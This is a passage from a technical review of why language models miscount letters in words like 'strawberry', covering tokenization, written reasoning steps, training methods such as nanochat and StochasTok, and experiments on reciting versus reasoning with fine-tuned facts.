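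The tendency to answer "1" may well be due to miscalibration. Researchers could test this in the Qwen models by adding a constant to each digit's score, choosing the constants on some words and measuring accuracy on others. If accuracy came close to a probe's, that would suggest the digits' scores already contained the count, and there would be no need to propose a mechanism that hides it. Miscalibration fits the LLaMA models less well, because they already give the three answers about equally often and a constant would have little to correct.

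The same problem of fair comparison arises in research on factual questions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions and used it to choose answers to new ones. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat choosing the answer with the highest output probability by up to 32 percentage points on two general tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, the advantage was 38 to 52 points. But they used the fifty known answers to set up the hidden-state measure and none to adjust the output probabilities, so part of the advantage may come from calibration. When fitted on one of the general tests, the measure also worked on related subjects in the other, but not on TruthfulQA.

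Other results suggest that hidden states contain little information about whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the question alone, which was within the noise. The gain was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. A model's own processing determines whether it refuses, so that decision must be reflected in its hidden states. But the model may have no information about whether its answer is true, because that depends on the world. The number of p's in "apple" is a fact about the world in this sense, so a model can only represent it if training has taught it the word's letters.

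### What fine-tuning may add

If a model already encodes letter counts but fails to report them, fine-tuning on stated counts can raise accuracy without teaching it anything about letters. The training only has to connect the existing count to the right number in the answer. This may be why training GPT-4o on counts of the letter r also improved its counting of m.

Connecting the model's internal count to its answer seems to require practice with counts, not just with producing digits. When Garcia retrained the nine digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7", counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. Retraining them on counting examples raised it to 51.5%.

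Some of the gain from fine-tuning may need no new connection either. Villuri and colleagues improved answers by using worked examples, without changing any weights. A fine-tuning study could therefore first measure how much a few examples in the prompt, or a fitted constant for each digit, raise the original model's accuracy. Only the improvement beyond that would need to be explained by what fine-tuning changed in the weights. Fitting the constants requires only the digits' scores, so it would also work for a closed model whose developer reports token probabilities.

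A connection may also work only for the form of question used in training. Garcia trained digit rows on everyday counting prompts, and they reached 65.2% on kinds of things not in the training set. On artificial prompts about the same task, they reached 18.0%, slightly below the unchanged model's 20.7%. The count directions for the two kinds of prompt were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.114. A model trained on "The word strawberry contains three r's" might likewise learn to report counts for new words in that sentence but fail when a question is worded differently. Reworded questions about held-out words would test this. If the original model's hidden states contain no count beyond what the word-only floor explains, there is no count to connect to the answer, and fine-tuning must either teach the model about letters or store the answers.

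## Training that makes letters usable

A model that cannot give a letter count directly can still write the word out, letter by letter, before it answers. Most models can count letters this way, provided that they have learned in training what the written steps require.

### Writing the word out first

To answer immediately, a model has to recall the letters inside "str", "aw" and "berry" and count the r's in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, each letter becomes a token in the text, which the model can then use like any word in the prompt. Each token it writes also gives it another pass through all its layers.

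The count can then grow one step at a time. If ℓᵢ is the letter at position i, q the letter in question and cᵢ the count so far,

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + [ℓᵢ = q], starting from c₀ = 0,

where the bracket is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For the r's in strawberry, this gives:

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

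The last count is three, and the model only has to copy it into the answer. Since the running count is in the text, it matters much less whether the output head can read a count from the hidden states.

To count letters in writing, a model must spell the word correctly, go through the letters while keeping a total, and do both without being told to. Training can teach any one of these without the others. A model that spells "strawberry" as "strawbery" will find only two r's, even if it counts carefully. A model that can both spell and count may still answer a plain question at once, without writing out the letters. Three prompts can tell these failures apart. The first asks only for the spelling. The second supplies the ten separate letters and asks how many are r's. The third asks the plain question, to test whether the model spells the word before answering.

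Mistakes add up over the steps. Writing out ten letters, with a running count after each, takes 20 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is right only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 98% of the time. Written steps therefore help only if each one is easy for the model.

Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of 500 words by default, and in nearly all of them when prompted to reason first. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-4o's weights must already have contained the spellings and a way of counting. Its default errors came mainly from not reasoning before it answered.

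When Xu and Ma fed words to models as separate letter tokens, without the steps, the models counted about as badly as before, or worse. Separate tokens solve the spelling problem, but the model still has to produce the total in one pass.

### Models that could spell but not edit

In 2024, *CUTE* found the same gap between spelling a word and using that spelling. It tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, mostly on very common English words. Most of the models spelled the words very well but did much worse when asked whether a word contained a given letter, or when asked to insert, replace or swap letters. For example, inserting a b after every e turns "there" into "thebreb".

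The models could usually carry out the same operations on the words of a sentence, so they understood the instructions. Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower when inserting letters than when inserting words. *CUTE* concludes that models can spell their tokens but fail to use the spellings effectively.

Each prompt also ended with an opening quotation mark, so the model had to write the edited word immediately, without first spelling out the original. A model might have succeeded if it had written t, h, e, r, e, then inserted the b's and joined the letters. The results therefore show only that the models could not edit words without intermediate steps.

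*CUTE* also includes random strings of consonants, such as "fxqg", which tokenizers cut into pieces of 1.6 letters on average, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did at least as well on these strings as on ordinary words in every task except joining separate letters together, where they sometimes turned "c q n r w" into "conquer". Separate letters seem to help with editing, although they did not help with counting in Xu and Ma's tests. This is likely because editing consists mostly of copying letters already in the prompt, while the model has to compute a count.

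### The nanochat recipe

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025, a set of programs for training a small chatbot from start to finish at low cost. In a guide posted to the project's GitHub discussions, he used the strawberry question to show how to add an ability to such a model.

The recipe has two kinds of exercise. In the first, the model spells a word with commas between the letters. The commas keep the tokenizer from merging letters into pieces such as "berry", so no token contains more than one letter. The second kind asks how many times a letter occurs in a word. The example answer spells the word in the same way, goes through the letters with a running count, checks the result with a line of Python code and then gives the number.

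Spelling practice teaches the model which letters its tokens contain, and the worked answers teach it how to count them. Every counting question in the training data has an answer that starts by spelling the word, so the model also learns the habit of spelling before it counts. In the Python check, the program receives the word as characters, so the model only has to copy the word and the letter into the code. A model could get the right answer this way without being able to spell the word.

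A spelling exercise such as "strawberry: s,t,r,a,w,b,e,r,r,y" states a fact about the word, just as "strawberry contains three r's" does. But the model can use the spelling to answer questions about any letter, and the counting exercises give it practice in doing so. It still has to learn the spelling of each token. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on stated spellings, it improved very little on words whose tokens it had not practised. Nanochat addresses this by drawing its exercises from a list of several hundred thousand English words, which covers most of the vocabulary. Its test questions come from the same list, so a high score reflects both new words and practised ones.

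*nanochat d24* (2026), an independent run of a 24-layer version, reports 0% accuracy on the counting test before fine-tuning, 79.7% after fine-tuning and 87.1% after reinforcement learning, a further stage that rewards right answers. The 0% is weak evidence about the model's spelling, because it also scored 0% on school maths problems at that stage and probably could not yet answer open questions in the expected form. Runs without the spelling practice or the Python check would show how much each contributes.

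### Whether practised steps transfer

Learning to write steps for one question does not guarantee that a model will use them for another. Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on single tasks, with detailed reasoning before each answer, and tested it on all four of their tasks:

| Fine-tuned on | Count a given letter | Recognise part of a word | Count all letters | Count different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
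| No task | 34.6% | 58.2% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Counting a given letter | 70.4% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| Counting different letters | 45.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% | 87.2% |

A person who had written out the word could do all four tasks by looking at it. Llama 3 doubled its accuracy at counting a given letter but got worse at the other three tasks. Training it to count different letters raised its accuracy at counting a given letter by about ten points but nearly halved its accuracy at counting all letters.

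Llama 3 had to answer different kinds of questions from the one it was trained on, while GPT-4o, which got better at counting m after fine-tuning on bare counts of r, only had to answer the same question about another letter. Llama 3's seemingly worse result is therefore not directly comparable. Llama 3 may have learned spelling and counting as a single routine for one kind of question. Practicing spelling separately, as in nanochat, might let it use spelling for other kinds. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3 on the same counting task, giving one extra spelling practice, and comparing them on the other three tasks.

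### Splitting tokens at random

Some methods are meant to make letters available inside the model, so that it depends less on written steps. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the training text is split into tokens. After the usual tokenizer has run, the program picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that make up the same string, if the vocabulary contains such a pair. With the standard setting, it does this 100 times in a text of 1,000 tokens. For example, it might split "hug" into "h" and "ug", and later split "ug" into "u" and "g".

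This can work even if no sentence in the text states a spelling. The random splits deliberately increase the variation in tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald proposed as a source of spelling knowledge.

Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on web text, with and without random splits. They then fine-tuned all the models on 10,000 word-game questions, using ordinary tokens. The questions asked, for example, which of four words has the most n's, is the longest or ends in "ad". The model trained with random splits soon reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the one trained without them did not. The results were similar for a model with 275 million parameters and for letter tasks based on *CUTE*. The splits did not lower scores on general language tests.

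This training also works when it comes late. After 30,000 ordinary steps, the small model needed only 2,000 more with random splits to learn the word games almost perfectly. GPT-2 improved greatly after 7,000 extra steps with random splits, while the same amount of extra training on ordinary tokens made no difference.

However, the word games are a weak test of how well the models handle new words. All the words came from a list of 1,000, so with four options per question, each word appeared about 40 times in the fine-tuning data, and a model could have learned facts about individual words. But this was true of every model, so the difference between them must come from the earlier training.

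Sims and colleagues also tested the models on questions about longer parts of words than those in the fine-tuning data, although the paper's appendix describes the test parts as shorter. The model trained with random splits still answered almost perfectly, while the ordinary model's accuracy dropped. In a separate experiment on addition, training with random splits let a model add numbers correctly however the tokenizer had divided the digits.

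The model's hidden states for different splits of a word moved closer together from layer to layer, which did not happen in the ordinary model. This suggests that the model maps the splits to a common representation, but that representation could encode the word's identity rather than its letters. Sims and colleagues did not change the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so they did not test for a usable representation of spelling.

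### Giving letters a fixed place in the hidden state

An older method builds such a test into training. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) decided in advance where a model should store letters. They used T5-small, whose hidden states have 512 numbers, and divided 256 of these into 16 slots of 16 numbers, each for one letter of a token.

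Suppose the task is to reverse a string, so that "abc" becomes "cba". During training, the researchers run the model on "def" and copy the contents of the slot for d into the slot for c in "abc". If the slots hold the letters, the model is now working on "abd" and should answer "dba". Training penalises any other answer, and the model also trains on unaltered examples as usual. Since the researchers copy letters between different positions, the model has to encode a letter the same way wherever it occurs.

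Huang and colleagues' tasks did not include counting, but the same exchange would work for it. Copying an r into the slot for the u in "bury" should raise the count of r's from one to two.

The method helped most with tokens that had not appeared in the training data for the task:

| Task | Ordinary training | With letter slots |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 0.3% | 28.0% |
| Unscramble a word | 2.9% | 72.6% |
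| Find a hidden word | 24.1% | 61.3% |
| Convert units by moving a decimal point | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Correct a spelling mistake | 63.2% | 63.9% |

But Huang and colleagues supplied the spelling of these new tokens, so the model did not have to know it. They replaced each new token with familiar tokens and filled the familiar tokens' slots with the average pattern for each letter of the new one. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work with letters once they are in its hidden states, but it does not show how the letters of an unfamiliar token would get there.

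Separate letter tokens also remained much better for reversal. With letters as both input and output, T5-small reversed 97.3% of the strings containing new tokens. The slots were better for tasks that combine letters with meaning, such as choosing between "actual" and "actually" to correct "actuall" in a sentence. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task, so they did not show that one model could use the same slots for several tasks.

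### How late letter skills appear

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied why ordinary training doesn't make letters available to models sooner. In *The Strawberry Problem*, they trained small models on artificial words, each a random string of four, six or eight characters with its own token. The models practised 19 exercises, seven on whole words and twelve on letters, such as removing every r or reversing each word. None of the exercises involved counting.

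The models learned the word exercises fairly easily. On the letter exercises, their accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with a larger vocabulary or longer tokens. Adding a small module that gives the model direct access to each token's letters made it come much sooner. For words of four characters, the letter skills emerged after these numbers of training steps:

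| Model size | Vocabulary | Ordinary model | With letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 8,192 | Over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 million parameters | 16,384 | Over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

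Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which describes how separate links join up into a network. In their account, the model gradually learns links between tokens and letters. Isolated links are of little use, but at a certain point most of them join into one connected network, and the model can suddenly handle tokens in general. For a vocabulary of V tokens with K letters each, the theory predicts that the number of steps needed grows in proportion to

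√(V × K).

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the number of steps by √2, or about 1.41. The factors in the table for ordinary models fit this well, at 1.44 for 45 million parameters and 1.36 for 150 million. This does not show that such a network forms inside the model, since another process could produce the same curve. Cosma and colleagues describe the letter module as removing the effect of vocabulary size, but the smallest model with the module also took 1.43 times as many steps when the vocabulary doubled.

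Cosma and colleagues compare learning a token's letters to learning commonsense facts, which people rarely write down because everyone knows them. Ordinary text offers more help than this comparison suggests, because a model can learn about letters from the way a tokenizer splits words, and from grammar and meaning, as Sato and Sasano showed. The artificial words in Cosma and colleagues' experiments provide none of these clues, so the delays may be longer than in real training. Even so, when they used sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, their ordinary small model did not learn the letter exercises at all.

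### Leading models with and without written steps

Results for larger models depend heavily on whether they may write out steps before answering. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter told seven models to give only the final number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time but found its last occurrence only 32.4% of the time. Long tokens are one obstacle to finding positions, and spelling the word out would remove it by giving each letter its own token.

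Uzan and Pinter also checked whether models fail on the same words. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for counting and substantial for finding last occurrences. They conclude that only the errors in finding last occurrences follow a shared pattern. But more errors mean more overlap by chance. Two models that made independent errors at the average rates would overlap by about 13% in counting and 51% in finding last occurrences. The difference between the tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether models find the same words hard.

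Leading models now count letters in ordinary words almost without error when they write out the steps or use code. GPT-4o could do this in 2024. Xu and Ma found that models trained for programming solved their counting tasks when asked to write Python, but failed when asked the question directly. Much smaller models can now do well too. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made no counting errors in 200 valid answers about random strings when the prompt included four examples, though it made some on English text.

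Without written steps, even recent models can do very badly on tasks that require a total. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems that include deciding which of two symbols appears more often in a sequence. With reasoning switched off, the model's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other setting, from low to high, it was nearly perfect and used more reasoning tokens on larger problems. These were not letter problems, and most of the sequences were much longer than a word, so GPT-5.2 may well count letters in short words correctly without written steps. But the result shows that a model much more capable than GPT-4o still needs them for longer counts.

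Models also do not always use the steps when they need them. Hou, Hu and Zhang report in *SubTokenTest* that models still struggle with letter counting despite better reasoning. The November 2025 failures in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* come from a few deliberate attempts to trip up ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, so they do not give a failure rate. They do suggest that models are not in the habit of spelling a word out before counting. A model that spells out "strawberrry" and counts the r's should reach four, while one that mistakes the question for the familiar one about "strawberry" may answer "three". Asking the same models to spell each word before answering would show whether they are unable to spell it or just don't do so unprompted.

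## Reciting a trained fact and reasoning with it

Letter counts are an awkward test of what models learn from stated facts. If a model can say that strawberry has three r's but can do nothing else with the word's letters, the cause may be that the tokenizer hides them, or that models learn every stated fact in this limited way. Invented facts help separate these explanations. An invented metal appears in no earlier training text, and a model can reason about it without knowing how to spell its name. Experiments with such facts have found a similar gap between reciting a fact and reasoning with it, so tokenization cannot be the whole explanation.

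### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this. They invented celebrities with unique descriptions, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". For 30 of them, the training text always put the name before the description, and for another 30 it always put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible.

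After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered newly worded questions with this accuracy:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-1 models failed in the same way, and increasing the data to 40,000 sentences did not help. Yet when the prompt contained the fact and three solved examples, nearly every GPT-3 model reversed the fact every time.

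The likely cause is the training error. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne lowers −log P(description | name), whereas the reverse question depends on P(name | description). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description).

A system that followed this rule would raise both probabilities together. A language model does not derive one from the other, because the correction changes only how the model gets from the name to the description.

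Berglund and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained Llama-1 models on instructions to give certain answers to certain questions.

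Later work supports the word-order explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders makes forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal, and that the models had not failed to understand inverse relations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden parts of sentences, so the models sometimes had to predict the name from the description. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, BERT-Large scored 86.4% and Gemma-3 4B, trained with a related method, scored 45.0%. Both models scored zero when the researchers never hid the names.

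Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared hidden states for the two directions of each fact. The states were far apart, and in Gemma, a linear probe given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models store the two directions separately. But they took the states just before the model answers, when it is about to produce a description in one direction and a name in the other. The states could differ at that point even if both answers drew on one shared store in earlier layers. A more direct test would change the stored forward fact and check whether the reverse answer also changes.

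### Recalling an attribute and working with it

Reversal is a demanding test, since people also find some things harder to recall backwards. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested something simpler. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied Communications. Each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. The models recalled nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the subjects studied.

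Next, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions that use a fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. They tested the models on 50,000 other people, whose biographies were in the training text but who had not appeared in any such training question. They also asked which of two people was born in a later month of the year, and which had studied a "luckier" subject according to an arbitrary ranking of 100. Some models learned to write the relevant attribute before the answer, as in "October. Yes."

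| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, 10,000 people in fine-tuning | Direct answer, 50,000 people | Attribute written first, 10,000 people | Attribute written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 87.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckier subject? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 88.8% | 99.6% |

A model only has to sort twelve months into two groups to answer the question about even months, but 10,000 examples were not enough for it to learn to do this reliably without writing the month first. A larger model trained on 2.5 million examples still did little better than chance at comparing two subjects without writing them down first. Models that first wrote down the two subjects learned the ranking from the same number of people, so the ranking was not too hard to learn.

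A small calculation locates the remaining errors. With 10,000 people in fine-tuning, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified a right month correctly and guessed after a wrong one, its accuracy would be

0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%,

which is close to the measured 94.2%. Once the month was in the text, then, the model almost always classified it correctly. Practice with written attributes helped much less when the model had to answer directly. Accuracy on even months rose only from 75.9% to 80.3%, and on subjects from 52.5% to 54.1%.

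Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot efficiently manipulate facts stored in their weights without written steps. With enough examples, though, the models did learn to classify months for people they had never been asked about. More examples greatly improved their comparisons of two of twelve months but hardly improved their comparisons of two of 100 subjects, so the number of possible values seems to matter as well.

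Allen-Zhu and Li also found that GPT-4 compared the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1950 correctly 71.1% of the time, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the training data contain fewer examples for the earlier period. Dates within one decade are also closer together and so harder to compare.

Writing out the attribute helps for the same reason as spelling a word before counting its letters.

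### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

If the difficulty lies in using facts from the weights, a model should do better with the same facts in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned the model on a set of texts or put the texts in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt included only an eighth of the texts. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers.

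The tests covered four kinds of material:

- 3,600 sentences about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment.
- 100 comparisons between things with nonsense names, each repeated in ten training examples. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp.
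- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense words for their names and properties.

On the reversed celebrity facts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect with the texts in its prompt and close to 0% after fine-tuning. Each question offered one right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever description the question gave. It had learned which answers are common, like the models that answer "1" to every letter count.

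Putting the texts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons and a larger one on the syllogisms. In the articles about categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach them. If the text states that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds through the wings. When the articles gave only a category's parent, the model had difficulty inferring anything else about the category with either prompting or fine-tuning. A smaller Gemini model did worse on some questions, including syllogisms, with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

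Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the training texts, then adding these to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one, and often better. But if the added text states that glon are less dangerous than femp, a fine-tuned model that says so is reciting. The reasoning took place before the fine-tuning, when the added text was written, so the result does not show that the fine-tuned model can reason from a fact in its weights.

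### A metal that melts when cooled

O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, measured more directly how well a model that can state a fact can also use it. The main experiments taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 247 invented facts, each in a separate LoRA fine-tuning run. One of them is "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." Most of the facts contradict what a model would expect, so general knowledge leads to wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 1% to 7% of the questions correctly, depending on their type.

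One training set repeated the fact in a single sentence with two trivial framings. The other had 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked conclusions and contrasts with the usual expectation. A different model wrote the test questions, so that the training examples would not give away their wording. The table shows the results after 24 steps on the repeated sentence and 96 steps on the varied examples:

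| Type of question | Example | Repeated sentence | Varied examples | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State Zorvathine's unusual temperature property. | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrase | What phase change occurs when it gets colder than −10 °C? | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Application | How would you liquefy a solid sample? | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Composition | Could a solid Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | 40% | 60% | 83% |
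| Counterfactual | Would cooling make it melt or freeze? | 23% | 45–50% | 75% |

Composition questions require the model to combine the new fact with something it should have learned earlier, here that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold. Counterfactual questions test whether the model's answer follows the new fact or the answer it would usually give.

These figures use strict grading, which requires the conclusion that the question asks for. Suppose the model is asked how to liquefy a solid sample and replies, "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C." Strict grading marks this wrong, because the reply does not say what to do with the sample. Lenient grading marks it right, because the stated fact implies the answer. "Cool it below −10 °C" passes both, and "Heat it" fails both. O'Neill uses the difference to measure how often a model states the fact without drawing the conclusion:

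gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy.

After 96 steps, training on varied examples scored 10.1 points higher than training on the repeated sentence under strict grading, averaged over all five types of question. Under lenient grading, the repeated sentence scored 13.6 points higher, so a study that used only lenient grading would have concluded that repetition works better.

### Repetition and variety

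In a comparison on 40 facts, training on the repeated sentence left a gap of 26 points. The gap was also 26 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and 28 points when O'Neill trained all the weights of the smaller model instead of using LoRA. Training on varied examples left a gap of 3 or 4 points in each case.

Training longer on the repeated sentence did not help. Between 24 and 192 steps, strict accuracy stayed between 39% and 41% on composition questions and between 21% and 23% on counterfactual ones. Recall of the sentence was almost perfect from the start, so the model had little more to learn from further repetition.

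The varied examples included worked conclusions, which might have taught the model to draw similar ones. To test this, O'Neill trained the model on 24 prompts that asked only for recall or paraphrase. On 32 facts, with three runs each and 192 steps per run, these prompts reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points without any worked conclusions. Training only on examples with conclusions produced scores 8.7 points lower than training on the recall and paraphrase prompts.

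Paraphrases and conclusions are hard to tell apart for this kind of fact, though. A training prompt that asks what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C, with the answer that it melts, is close to asking whether cooling makes it melt or freeze. It is less similar to the question about liquid nitrogen, which also requires knowing something about liquid nitrogen. Breaking down the 5.4-point gap by question type would show whether paraphrases help equally with both.

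Part of the gap may also arise because the model stops writing too early. Once a model has replied with the fact, it can use that fact in whatever it writes next, and Qwen3-4B answered 91% of application questions correctly when the fact was in the prompt. It might have reached the conclusion if it had written another sentence, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did after writing the month. O'Neill switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Asking the model to state the fact and then answer would show how much of the gap remains.

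However, stopping early cannot explain all the failures. The largest gap between strict and lenient accuracy on any type of question was 42 points. Strict accuracy on counterfactual questions was 23%, so lenient accuracy was at most 65%. On at least a third of those questions, the model neither gave the right answer nor stated the fact that implies it.

Varied wording may make a fact more useful to a model that has been given the name, without helping it find the name from the description. This would explain the apparent conflict between O'Neill's result and the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues used 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order, and found no benefit for reversed questions. O'Neill's test questions all name the metal, as the training sentence does, and none asks which metal melts when cooled.

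Even training on varied examples did not make a fact in the weights as useful as one in the prompt. The best alternative O'Neill tried was training the model to imitate the answers it gives when the fact is in the prompt. This reached 70% on composition questions, 13 points lower than with the fact in the prompt. Models also mostly failed questions that required combining two facts they could use separately, although O'Neill tested only fourteen pairs.

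### What remains after later training

O'Neill also taught the model twenty facts one after another and then retested the earlier ones. The model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly when taught with repeated sentences and 46% when taught with varied examples. In a repeat with different facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. After a hundred facts, accuracy with varied examples fell to between 25% and 28%.

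This could mean that a fact learned by repetition is more fragile, or that later training by repetition does more damage. O'Neill separated the two by teaching 24 facts with each kind of data, followed by ten further facts with each kind. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly after both kinds of initial training:

| Training on the earlier fact | Accuracy after ten facts with repeated sentences | Accuracy after ten facts with varied examples |
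|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later training accounted for almost all of the difference. Later training on repeated sentences also damaged the model more generally. Even with the earlier fact back in the prompt, accuracy was 45.5 points lower than after later training on varied examples. One reason may be that training steps on a single sentence change the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples.

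A fact can leave a trace in the model after the model stops answering questions about it. O'Neill measured the log-probability of each fact's original sentence before training on it, just after, and after all twenty facts. The share of the increase that remained is

(log P_end − log P_before) / (log P_after − log P_before).

If training raises a fact's log-probability from −40 to −2 and it later falls to −14, the share of the gain that remains is 26/38, or 68%. For facts that the model learned by repetition but later got wrong on every question, the median share was 69%. An estimate that corrects for general drift in the model gives 57% to 67%. More than two thirds of the wrong answers about these facts contained material from facts taught later.

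The model could therefore still assign the sentence a fairly high probability while answering a question about it with another fact's content. O'Neill interprets this as lost access to a fact that is still stored. The evidence is indirect, because the sentence's high probability does not show that the model could recover the fact in any other form. It does show that a model can have a low training error on a sentence and still fail every question about it.

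### From one metal to many words

O'Neill's questions have close equivalents for a single letter count:

| Type of question | Question about strawberry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many r's does strawberry contain? | Three |
| Paraphrase | How often does r occur in strawberry? | Three times |
| Application | If you delete one r from strawberry, how many are left? | Two |
| Composition | Does strawberry have as many r's as a tricycle has wheels? | Yes |
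| Counterfactual | Does strawberry have two r's or three? | Three |

If O'Neill's results carry over, a model trained on 24 differently worded statements of this count should answer the last three questions better than one trained on a single repeated sentence. That would be more than recitation, because the training text would not have stated that two r's are left or mentioned a tricycle. But the model could work out every answer from the number three, without knowing where the r's are or what the other letters are.

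The number of r's in "strawberry" does not imply the number in "orchard". Similarly, the fact about Zorvathine implies that a Zorvathine container cannot hold liquid nitrogen, but it implies nothing about another invented metal. To count the letters in a new word, a model must have learned something about that word's tokens, from earlier training or from many stated counts.

A letter-counting experiment could therefore vary its training data in two ways. Stating one word's count in many wordings may help a model use that count. Giving counts for many words may help it find what those counts have in common, as when GPT-4o learned from thousands of words and then counted r's in new ones. In an exploratory test that resembles the second case, Lampinen and colleagues used only examples to teach Gemini invented rules for rewriting mathematical expressions. Fine-tuning worked better as the number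 of examples grew, and the model did about as well on combinations of expressions absent from training as on new examples of trained combinations. The score gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one, so it does not show how often the model applied the rules without error.

A model that stores the number of r's in each token must retrieve several of these numbers and add them before it answers, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to retrieve two people's attributes and compare them. Direct comparison worked fairly well for the twelve birth months after many examples, but failed for 100 subjects of study. A token rarely contains more than two r's, so adding such counts may be closer to comparing months. This would fit GPT-4o's success on new words after fine-tuning on bare counts, though GPT-4o is also much larger and may already have known the spellings.

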